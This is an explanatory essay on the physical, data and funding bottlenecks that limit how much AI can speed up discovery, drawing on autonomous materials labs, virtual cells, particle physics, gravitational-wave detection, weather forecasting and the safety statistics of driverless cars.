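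1. People choose target crystals that calculations predict to be stable, or very nearly so.
2. A program that has learned from published recipes proposes up to five sets of ingredients for each target, and another program proposes a temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays.
4. Software compares the X-ray pattern with the patterns of known and predicted crystals, and estimates how much of the target has formed.
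5. If the target makes up less than half of the product, another program proposes a new recipe, and the robots try again.

The program in the last step learns which pairs of powders react and what they form. If two recipes lead to the same intermediate product, the laboratory doesn't have to try both at every temperature. In some cases this ruled out up to 80% of the possible recipes. For one calcium iron phosphate, the program avoided intermediates that left little energy to drive the final reaction and found a route that left almost ten times as much. This raised the yield by about 70%.

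The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that it had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58, which suggested that a single laboratory could discover hundreds of materials a year.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought two-thirds were probably known materials in which elements share positions. An ordered crystal often produces extra peaks in its X-ray pattern, but these can be too weak to see if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. A good match with the predicted crystal is therefore not enough to show that a compound is new. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers also have to show that no known material, or mixture of known materials,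 explains the pattern equally well.

In their *Author Correction* to the paper, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said that "new" had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 successes out of 57 targets. They classed four others as inconclusive and dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The revised paper counts a target as made even if its elements are partly disordered.

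The correction shows that the critics were largely right about novelty. The A-Lab showed that robots can make many powders from a list with little help, which is useful, but it did not show that they can discover materials at that rate. The experiments took 17 days, and establishing what they had produced took about two years. Faster robots would not have shortened that second step, although better software for reading X-ray patterns might have.

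### How often predicted compounds form

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida have since tested predictions from three large databases (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, 2026). They chose 34 compounds of three elements each, all at or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, which is faster than heating powders, and measured the products with X-rays. They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

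Three of the 34 met this standard, and all three contain platinum. One had the structure that one database predicted, but not the structure in the database the group had chosen it from. Ten other compounds formed, but elements that should have occupied separate positions were mixed together. Eleven broke up into several substances. Other chemists had already made three more, but the group learned this only from a later, more thorough search of the literature.

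Di Gianluca et al. compare their results with earlier tests, including those by Gautier et al., Narayan et al. and Prein et al. The success rates range from zero to nearly 100%.

| Test | Compounds attempted | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | Predicted ordered structure, not reported before |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 3 | Predicted ordered structure, not reported before |
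| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | Predicted compound formed |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | Compound made; six of the seven were already known |
| Szymanski and colleagues, corrected | 57 | 36 | Target formed, even if partly disordered |

Gautier and colleagues limited their search to one family of compounds, all with 18 outer electrons per formula unit. Chemists already understood that family well, which may be why almost every prediction worked. Gautier's team also did their own energy calculations for each set of elements, but so did Narayan and colleagues, who had no successes.

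Chemists can also filter the predictions before testing them. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a program that estimates, from the formula alone, how likely the elements are to mix. None of the compounds with more than a 50% chance of mixing formed as predicted, and the three new compounds all had a chance of 20% or less. Using this filter first could have avoided many of the failures, but not all, because several compounds with a chance of 5% or less also failed to form.

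Newer AI programs have had the same trouble with disorder. Microsoft's MatterGen, which generates crystals with properties a user requests, proposed a hard tantalum chromium oxide, and chemists then made a disordered version of it. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, reanalysed the published X-ray data and identified the product as part of a family of oxides known since 1971. A member of that family was in MatterGen's reference data. The exact proportions in the prediction had not been reported before, and chemists disagree about whether new proportions make a new material. But the known oxide is harder, so MatterGen did not improve on it.

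There is little reliable evidence on how much AI helps a commercial materials laboratory overall. The best-known figures came from a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to The Decoder, he claimed that an AI tool at a company with more than 1,000 researchers led to 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) said that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings.

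### What self-driving laboratories have achieved

GPT-5's work with Ginkgo Bioworks on making proteins without living cells is among the largest projects of this kind so far, with almost 5,000 recipes per round. The A-Lab is much slower, partly because it works with solids. Robots can measure out liquids fairly easily, but powders differ in density, hardness and how well they flow, and they often need grinding before they react.

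People still did a lot of the work in both cases. Ginkgo's staff fixed problems between rounds, and the A-Lab's researchers chose the targets and later checked the X-ray patterns by hand. King ranks scientific systems on a scale from 0, where people do all the scientific reasoning, to 5, where people play no part in the discovery. At level 3, a system chooses and runs experiments and learns from the results, but people set the goal and the list of actions it can take. He says most current systems cannot invent a new kind of experiment or decide by themselves which problems matter.

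Choosing experiments well also matters a great deal when each one is slow. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency built a system called Albert to test how well AI does this, using simulated instruments. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) asked language models to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible alloy. Each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. When the models could write their own analysis programs, GPT-5.4 used about 35 experiments on average and Gemini 3.1 used about 159, but Gemini 3.1 found better alloys. In a real laboratory that could run only one such experiment a day, that would take GPT-5.4 about five weeks and Gemini 3.1 about five months.

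Albert also had to discover the hidden rules of five imaginary worlds, each with about five rules that differ from Earth's. In the best of three attempts, GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither it nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three in any attempt. Scores had improved considerably over the previous six months, so newer models may already do better. But the instruments were simulated, so Albert's scores leave out the troubleshooting, such as fixing leaking gaskets, that takes up so much time in a real laboratory.

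Making each measurement quicker can also save time. Hur and Lee propose an AI agent for a laboratory that 3D-prints metal parts. Engineers normally measure a metal's strength by cutting a sample and pulling it until it breaks. The agent would instead estimate the strength from a quick hardness test, and request the slower test only when the estimate was uncertain. Within one family of alloys, hardness and strength usually rise together. But a part with hidden pores can be hard on the surface and still break easily, so the agent would also have to detect when the quick test is misleading. Hur and Lee are still building the laboratory and have not yet shown how much time the method saves.

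Robots can also produce the records needed for later predictions. *The Precursor Genome* describes 1,035 reactions that the A-Lab has carried out with 46 ingredients, which is the number of pairs that 46 ingredients can form. Each record includes the measured temperatures, the weights before and after, and the products. At the A-Lab's earlier pace, the reactions would take about seven weeks. Chemists rarely publish the reactions that fail, so a program could learn things from a complete set like this that it couldn't learn from the literature.

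### Virtual cells

A *virtual cell* is a computer model that would predict how a living cell responds to a drug, a mutation or any other change. Biologists could then simulate thousands of experiments and carry out only the most promising ones. McCarty says that more than a hundred scientists are working on this at the Arc Institute, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and elsewhere. He also says that nobody can yet reliably predict something as simple as whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*.

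One difficulty is that cells often compensate for damage. When scientists removed a gene called Akt1 from mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the others seemed normal. Related proteins can perform some of the missing protein's functions. No one could have predicted these results from the gene's DNA sequence alone.

Records of undisturbed cells don't solve the problem either, because they show which genes are active together but not which gene affects which. Biologists therefore need *perturbation data*, which record what happens after somebody deliberately changes a cell. In a common method called Perturb-seq, researchers give each cell in a dish a piece of genetic material that turns a particular gene up or down. They then read each cell's RNA to see which gene they changed and how the other genes responded. Researchers can test thousands of genes at once in one dish.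 But reading the RNA normally destroys the cell, so researchers who want to follow a change over time have to prepare separate cells for each time point.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested how well AI models predict such changes. They used measurements of human leukaemia cells in which biologists had increased the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together. They trained seven deep-learning models on the single genes and 62 of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other 62. They also made predictions with a simple rule that assumes two genes act independently. If gene A doubles the amount of some RNA and gene B triples it, the rule predicts that together they will multiply it by six.

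All seven models had larger errors than the simple rule. For genes missing from their training data, none of the models consistently beat a basic linear model or even the average of the training results. The linear model improved when it could learn from other perturbation experiments, but gained much less from large collections of data on undisturbed cells. This is fairly direct evidence that virtual cells lack perturbation data.

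In a reply, Henry Miller and colleagues (2025) argued that the usual scores are misleading. Changing one gene barely affects most others, so a prediction of the average response looks accurate for every experiment, even though it is the same whichever gene is changed. They used scores that give more weight to the genes that respond and that measure how close a prediction comes to a repeat of the experiment. On these scores, several deep-learning models beat the simple baselines.

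The reply makes a good case that the models learn something. To replace an experiment, though, a model's predictions must be about as reliable as a repeat of that experiment. A less accurate model can still help researchers choose which genes to test first.

Biologists are now collecting much more data on how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. Tahoe-100M, a dataset released in 2025, covers about 100 million cells from 50 cancer cell lines (populations of cancer cells kept growing in laboratories), treated with about 380 drugs at three doses each. Researchers grew the lines together in the same dishes so they didn't have to repeat every treatment 50 times. In the same year, the Arc Institute started a prediction contest using stem cells in which it had reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time. It withheld the results for 100 of the genes until the end, much like the contest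 that made AlphaFold well known.

Even these datasets cover a small part of what a cell can do. Humans have at least 20,000 genes, which form about 200 million pairs. Testing each pair in only 100 cells would take 20 billion cells, 200 times as many as in Tahoe-100M, and would cover only one type of cell at one moment. Researchers will have to use models to predict most combinations, and a good model could also be used to identify the pairs where the simple rule is most likely to fail. AlphaFold's task was easier in this respect, because most proteins have one main shape, while a cell's response depends on its type, its surroundings and the time since the change.

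### Which delays robots can remove

Automation saves the most time where a sample is waiting for a person or a machine. If the three steps of cloning take eight hours each, a robot that works through the night can finish in one day, while a person who works only during the day needs three. Blekhman lists many similar waits in biomedical research, such as queues for DNA sequencing, waiting lists for shared instruments and months of paperwork before animal studies.

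Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data within 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its system. The company built its own animal facility, had its procedures approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory rather than from the AI. This seems right about the testing, but the laboratory would be much less useful without a steady supply of designs.

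Growth and chemical reactions are harder to speed up. The A-Lab heated its samples for only four hours and failed to make 17 of its targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. The researchers then made two more of the targets by grinding up some of the failed products by hand and heating them again at a higher temperature. A robot could do the grinding, and a better program might choose ingredients that react faster. If the only option is to heat a sample for a week, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did with their three new compounds, the laboratory can heat many samples at once but still has to wait a week for the first result.

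Better predictions can sometimes remove the wait. Most microbes don't grow in laboratories, and biologists often spend a long time finding out what a new one needs. Cultivarium, a non-profit, trained a program to predict these needs from the microbe's DNA. McCarty reports that it was right about oxygen 92% of the time and about the best temperature 73% of the time, so biologists can start with conditions that will probably work.

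Experiments on ageing are the hardest to shorten. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some mouse models of disease give no meaningful results until the animals are old. Researchers can breed more mice at once or look for early signs in the blood that predict the disease, but they first have to let some mice grow old to find out whether those signs are reliable.

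## Physics, astronomy and weather: evidence that must be built for or waited for

Robots can speed up a laboratory only if its equipment exists and it has something to measure. Physicists and astronomers often need an instrument that nobody has built yet, or have the instrument but must wait for something to observe, such as an exploding star.

### From prediction to detection

In 1964 Peter Higgs and two other groups of theorists independently proposed that a field fills all of space and gives some particles their mass. If they were right, a new particle, the Higgs boson, should also exist. According to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, the ATLAS and CMS collaborations announced its discovery on 4 July 2012, 48 years after the proposal. Both teams run large detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which protons collide at almost the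 speed of light.

Albert Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. LIGO, a pair of American detectors that each use lasers to compare the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms, first observed one 99 years later, in September 2015.

| Stage | Higgs boson | Gravitational waves |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what to look for | 12 years (1964–1976) | 41 years (1916–1957) |
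| Developing technology and earlier instruments | 8 years (1976–1984) | 15 years (1957–1972) |
| Designing the instrument and getting it funded | 10 years (1984–1994) | 22 years (1972–1994) |
| Building it | 14 years (1994–2008) | 8 years (1994–2002) |
| Running, repairing and upgrading it until the detection | 4 years (2008–2012) | 13 years (2002–2015) |

The boundaries are approximate, because the stages overlapped. Better reasoning could probably have shortened the first stage most. Einstein doubted in 1936 that gravitational waves existed, and physicists agreed only around 1957 that the waves carry energy and could move a detector. In 1976, John Ellis, Mary Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos published the first thorough guide to how a Higgs boson might show up in experiments. But even a perfect understanding of gravity in 1916 would not have produced LIGO, because nobody had a laser until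 1960. And the Higgs theory didn't predict the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range of masses.

Funding problems caused much of the delay in the middle stages. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider in Texas that would have been larger than the LHC, after about $2 billion had been spent on it. CERN's member states approved the LHC a year later, at first planning to leave out a third of its main magnets to save money. By 1996 they had agreed to build the whole machine by 2005, but it didn't start until September 2008. Nine days later an electrical fault damaged dozens of magnets, and repairs took more than a year.

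LIGO ran for most of 2002 to 2010 and detected no gravitational waves. Engineers then replaced most of the equipment, and the improved detectors recorded a signal from two merging black holes four days before their first official run. Better analysis of the earlier data would probably not have helped much, since such signals were usually too weak for the old detectors.

### The High-Luminosity LHC

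CERN switched off the LHC on 29 June 2026 to turn it into the High-Luminosity LHC, which should produce collisions at up to ten times the rate of the original design. Workers will dismantle 1.2 kilometres of the accelerator and install new equipment, including stronger focusing magnets. CERN's *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024) puts the first beam in June 2030, 47 months after the last one, and has the machine running until 2041. CERN's *LS3 schedule change* (2022) had put the end of the shutdown in early 2029. The design study began in 2011, so the upgrade will have taken about 19 years if CERN keeps to the new date.

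The data will also take years to collect. Physicists measure them in inverse femtobarns, each corresponding to roughly 100 trillion proton collisions. ATLAS and CMS each gathered about 140 inverse femtobarns between 2015 and 2018. The target for the new machine is 3,000. At more than 250 a year, the rate given by Zerlauth (2025) of CERN, reaching it would take up to 12 years of running.

Above all, physicists hope to learn how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself. This affects whether empty space is stable, and whether the Higgs field switched on smoothly or abruptly in the early universe. An abrupt change could help explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. To measure the interaction, physicists need collisions that produce two Higgs bosons. Naked Science's *Физики ЦЕРН зафиксировали возможные следы парного рождения бозонов Хиггса* reports that only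 one such pair appears for every 1,500 single Higgs bosons.

Physicists express the strength of a signal in σ, the typical size of a random fluctuation. They claim a discovery at 5σ, which chance alone would produce about once in 3.5 million tries. In *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025), the two collaborations forecast that they will observe Higgs pairs at more than 7σ and measure the Higgs boson's interaction with itself to better than 30%. They also expect to be able to rule out a broad class of theories in which the Higgs field switched on abruptly. But they expect only to set an upper limit on the Higgs boson's interaction with the charm quark, at 1.5 times the predicted strength.

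These forecasts depend on the upgrade working. *Combination of searches for nonresonant Higgs boson pair production in proton-proton collisions* (2025), a CMS analysis, assumes that the new detector will measure particles as precisely as the old one did, despite more radiation damage and many more simultaneous collisions.

### Could cleverer physicists manage without it?

Amodei seems right that even superintelligent physicists would need more data to choose between theories. The ATLAS team combined 26 measurements of the Higgs boson and found that its interactions with five kinds of particle match the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics, to within uncertainties of 4 to 10%. A rival theory that changes those interactions by 2% fits the same data equally well. *Our Large Hadron Collider results hint at undiscovered physics* (Barter and Smith, 2026) describes particles whose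 behavior seems to conflict with the Standard Model, but nobody has confirmed the hints.

However, Amodei may underestimate how much more physicists can learn from each collision through better reasoning. Suppose 100 Higgs pairs are hidden among 10,000 other events that look similar. The number of other events varies at random by about √10,000, or 100, so the signal is only 1σ. Collecting 25 times as much data would yield 2,500 pairs and a typical variation of 500, which gives 5σ. But a program that could discard three-quarters of the other events in the original data without losing any pairs would reduce the variation to 50 and double the significance to 2σ. Reaching 2σ without the program would take four times as much data.

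In 2019 ATLAS and CMS forecast that 3,000 inverse femtobarns of data each would let them detect Higgs pairs with a combined significance of 4σ. Their 2025 forecast is more than 7σ with the same amount of data, and more than 5σ with 2,000 inverse femtobarns each. With the old methods, going from 4σ to 7σ would have taken about three times as much data. The collaborations particularly credit deep-learning programs that recognise which sprays of particles came from a Higgs boson. AI doesn't account for the whole gain, because CMS, for example, has also improved the system that decides which collisions to record.

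In other searches, extra data can matter more than better analysis. SciTechDaily's *A Glimpse of New Physics?* reports that ATLAS's evidence for Higgs bosons decaying into muons rose from 2σ to 3.4σ after three more years of data and several improvements in method. Part of that rise was luck, because the significance ATLAS expected beforehand rose only from 1.7σ to 2.5σ. The amount of data had slightly more than doubled, which could explain all of the expected increase.

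ATLAS and CMS expect theoretical calculations to be the largest remaining source of uncertainty for most of the Higgs boson's interactions. Superintelligent physicists could improve those calculations without a new collider. But even with machine learning and data from 2015 to 2023, ATLAS has only a 2.6σ hint of Higgs boson pairs, according to Naked Science, and needs many more collisions to confirm it. Duraisamy (2025) argues in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* that the bottleneck in high-energy physics has shifted towards managing complexity, but this seems wrong for Higgs pairs.

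Building a bigger accelerator would also take a long time. CERN's proposed successor to the LHC is a 91-kilometre ring that would start operating in the second half of the 2040s. AI might improve the design and, as Amodei suggests, shorten the construction, but governments would still have to decide to pay for the accelerator.

### Waiting for a supernova

On 23 February 1987, detectors in Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union recorded about two dozen neutrinos within 13 seconds. Neutrinos are very light particles that pass through almost everything. The ones detected that day came from an exploding star in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 168,000 light years away. The detections supported the theory that the core of such a star collapses and that most of the energy escapes as neutrinos. Physicists had built the Japanese detector, Kamiokande, for a different purpose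 and had finished an important upgrade only shortly before the neutrinos arrived.

Nobody has recorded another such burst since. Karolina Rozwadowska and colleagues (2021) estimated that about 1.6 stars per century explode in this way in the Milky Way. At that rate, there is about a 15% chance of at least one in the next ten years, and astronomers would have to wait 43 years for an even chance. A better theory of supernovae could help them decide what to look for, but it wouldn't shorten the wait.

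The expected number of events is

events = rate per unit of volume × volume observed × time

so astronomers who can't change the rate must watch a larger volume or watch for longer. A larger volume is expensive for neutrinos, because the number that reach a detector falls with the square of the distance. The Andromeda galaxy is about 15 times as far away as the Large Magellanic Cloud. To catch as many neutrinos from a similar explosion there, Kamiokande would have needed about 220 times as much water. Hyper-Kamiokande, a much larger detector under construction in Japan, should catch around ten, but this adds only one more large galaxy.

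Kamiokande was originally built to look for proton decay, a search in which a larger detector can more easily make up for a shorter wait. Nobody can wait for a particular proton to decay, so physicists monitor many at once. The water they monitor in Super-Kamiokande, the detector's successor, contains about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If protons last 10³⁴ years on average, roughly three of these should decay every four years. Super-Kamiokande started up in 1996 and physicists have found no convincing decay, which suggests that protons last even longer. They need more water to test much longer lifetimes within a career.

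### Quieter mirrors at LIGO

Astronomers can also observe a larger volume of space by making an existing instrument more sensitive. Gravitational waves weaken in proportion to the distance they travel, so halving LIGO's noise would let it detect the same kind of collision twice as far away, in eight times the volume. One year of observing would provide as many events as eight years did before.

AI has already removed one source of LIGO's noise in short tests. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) describes work on the control system that keeps LIGO's mirrors aligned. Tides and earthquakes disturb the instrument about ten trillion times more than even a strong gravitational wave does. The mirrors hang from pendulums, and the control system measures their tilt and pushes them back. But between 10 and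 30 vibrations a second, the tilt sensors pick up mostly noise, and the system shakes the mirrors by responding to it. Pushing less would reduce the shaking but could let the mirrors drift out of line.

The researchers, from Google DeepMind, LIGO and an Italian institute, trained a neural network in a simulation based on measurements of the real detector. At each moment the network received three scores between 0 and 1: one for keeping the mirrors aligned, one for pushing only gently at 8 to 30 vibrations a second, and one for avoiding faster vibrations. The training program multiplied the scores, so two good ones couldn't make up for a bad one. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for example, give only 0.08. The program also varied the simulated ground motion so that the network would cope with changing conditions.

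In December 2024 the network controlled one kind of mirror motion at LIGO's Livingston observatory for more than ten minutes. The noise from this control fell more than 30-fold between 10 and 30 vibrations a second, and up to 100-fold in parts of that range, while the mirrors stayed stable. This was the hardest alignment motion to control, but LIGO has hundreds of motions to stabilise and other sources of noise. Buchli and colleagues did not show that LIGO's total noise fell 30-fold or that the observatory detected more collisions. They say better sensitivity at these low frequencies could double the warning time before two neutron stars collide, which would give astronomers more time to point their telescopes.

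### AI weather forecasts

Weather forecasters get new weather every day and can check most forecasts within two weeks. They also have an excellent record of past weather in ERA5, an hourly description of the world's atmosphere since 1940. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) built ERA5 by combining measurements from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations with a physics model. The model fills the gaps between the instruments, so ERA5 is partly simulated, but the measurements keep correcting the model.

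Remi Lam and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained GraphCast on 39 years of ERA5 data. GraphCast uses the weather now and six hours ago to predict the weather six hours ahead. It takes 40 of these steps to produce a ten-day forecast, which takes less than a minute in total. It was more accurate than ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 comparisons, covering different quantities, heights and times ahead. In 2024 the company's GenCast, which produces many possible forecasts up to 15 days ahead, beat ECMWF's equivalent system on 97% of 1,320 comparisons. ECMWF began running its own AI model alongside its physics model in February 2025 and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

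These models need fresh observations because they can't work out today's weather from past weather. GraphCast starts each forecast from ECMWF's latest physics-based estimate of the atmosphere, which uses tens of millions of new observations a day. Aardvark, a model built by Anna Allen and colleagues (2025), skips that estimate and works directly from the observations.

Even with good observations, chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Since Edward Lorenz's work in the 1960s, meteorologists have usually put the limit for a particular day's weather at about two weeks. Fuqing Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated from simulations that making starting errors ten times smaller would extend useful forecasts by up to five days. That is about how long errors take to grow tenfold if they double every day and a half. Reducing the errors another tenfold would gain less time, because very small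 errors, such as those within a thunderstorm, can double in hours or less. Forecasters can still predict averages further ahead, such as how much warmer July will be than January.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim (2025) have challenged the two-week limit. They adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast's forecasts of 2020 until the forecasts matched what later happened as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful for more than 30 days. A forecaster couldn't do this in practice, because the adjustment uses the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. And when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to Pangu-Weather, another AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, so some of the adjustments probably just compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Tobias Selz and George Craig (2023) had found that Pangu-Weather fails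 to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors, a fault that can make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

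## Engineering: prototypes, mileage and wear

Unlike astronomers, engineers can usually build the thing they want to test. They also know the equations for most of what they build, including bridges, wings and circuits. But a design can satisfy those equations and still fail, because engineers have to decide which forces, materials and kinds of use to account for, and they can get this wrong.

London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side. Its designers hadn't allowed for how people walk on a moving surface. When a bridge sways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the bridge further in the direction it is already moving. The engineers later measured this push at about 300 newtons per person for every metre per second of the bridge's sideways speed. Friction in the bridge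 resists the sway, also in proportion to its speed, so the bridge stays fairly still until there are enough walkers to overcome the friction, which took about 160 people on one span.

Other failures come from small differences between units of the same product. In September 2016 Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 phone because some of the batteries caught fire. The company put the fault rate at about 24 phones per million, so a test of 1,000 phones would have had about a 2% chance of including a faulty one. Samsung handed out replacements with another supplier's battery, and some of those caught fire too, because of a different manufacturing fault. Its engineers tested about 200,000 phones to find the two causes.

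Wear takes longer to show. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. Investigators put another Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside it, so that each simulated flight took only minutes. The metal split within weeks, after 1,221 real flights and 1,836 simulated ones. The manufacturer had run a similar test before the crashes, and its fuselage section lasted far longer. But engineers had already used that section for a high-pressure test, which stretched the metal slightly and made it more resistant to cracking.

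### Validating a simulator

Before relying on an airflow simulation, engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly, for example by dividing the air into smaller and smaller cells until the answer stops changing. The formulas for turbulence are approximations, so engineers also compare the simulation's results with forces measured on a model aircraft in a wind tunnel. Since 2001 the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics has run workshops where many teams predict the drag on the same aircraft shape.

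A wind tunnel is a proxy too. How air flows around a wing depends partly on the Reynolds number,

Re = ρVL/μ

where ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the length of the wing from front to back and μ the air's viscosity. In the same air at the same speed, a model one-twentieth the size of the aircraft has one-twentieth of its Reynolds number. Some modern tunnels make up for this by using cold, pressurised nitrogen, which is denser and less viscous. The designers of the Lockheed C-141, a military transport of the 1960s, had no such tunnel. When the aircraft flew, the shock wave on its wing formed further back than it had on the model, which changed the loads on the structure.

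Decades of such comparisons now save a lot of testing. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, and 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009.

Small errors can still matter. An airliner's wing has to withstand 1.5 times the largest load that its designers expect in service. In February 2006 Airbus bent the wings of an A380 upwards to check this, and one broke at 1.45 times the largest expected load. The company's calculations were wrong by only about 3%, but the wing had failed the test. Airbus strengthened it and used the measurements to improve the calculations, which then showed that the new version would hold, so the company didn't have to break a second aircraft.

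### How many miles show that a car is safe

Human drivers cause many deaths in total but very few per mile, so it takes a long time to show that a driverless car does better. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), worked out how long for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless car has a death rate of F per mile, its chance of covering n miles without a death is

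(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn)

For 95% confidence that the car's rate is below the human one, n has to be so large that a car with the human rate would have at most a 5% chance of getting that far without a death. Solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05)/F ≈ 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover this distance in about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, adds that 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

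This is the best case. By the same reasoning, one death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the cars could show a lower injury rate than human drivers after less than 4 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

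### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But they had not covered that distance without a death. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, reports that they had been in two fatal crashes by 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to judge its death rate, but it has much more data on other crashes.

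| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 |
| Death, at the 2013 national rate | 3 | Not reported separately |

The first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages. The company bases its expected numbers on police records from the same cities, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, its cars had seven injury crashes. Human drivers would have had about 56 over the same distance, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would have had only about two, with about a 15% chance of having none.

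Waymo's staff have published their method in a peer-reviewed journal. Their comparison over 56.7 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent American body, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction at 81% for injury crashes and 68% for all crashes that a person would normally report to the police. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

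Some researchers remain unconvinced. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that about half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, so there are fewer people in the cars to get hurt. This is a fair criticism of the injury figures, but Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, calculates that Waymo travels fewer miles per death than average American drivers, who travel about 80 million. Two deaths in 127 million miles are too few to support this comparison. At the average rate, human drivers would have 1.6 deaths over that distance, and they would have two or more nearly half the time. The comparison also spreads a fatal collision between two human drivers over both cars' miles, but counts one involving a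 Waymo entirely against Waymo's miles.

Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of death rates will take about 2 billion miles. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace it would need roughly another eight years, or less than one year with ten times as many cars.

The software may change many times before then, and restarting the mileage count after every update would make it almost impossible to show that any version causes fewer deaths. But Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since an update can make a car more dangerous. After Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, the company installed a correction across its fleet by 17 November 2025. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, a year later the US road safety regulator began investigating whether the correction had worked, because most of the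 reported incidents happened after it was installed. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

Engineers can test new driving software in simulation before it goes on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that people cause, but a test based on human crashes can't reveal mistakes that people rarely make. Henry Liu, who studies driverless cars at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that about 95% of the cars' failures and accidents occur in situations that are routine for people.

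### The robot data gap

Waymo's cars collect data as they work, but most robots have much less data to learn from. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large AI model. Robots need video combined with a record of the motor commands that produced each movement. People can make these records by repeatedly steering a robot through a task, such as folding a towel. The largest collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and had taken slightly less than a year to gather. At that rate, it would take about 100,000 years to match the data used to train a chatbot.

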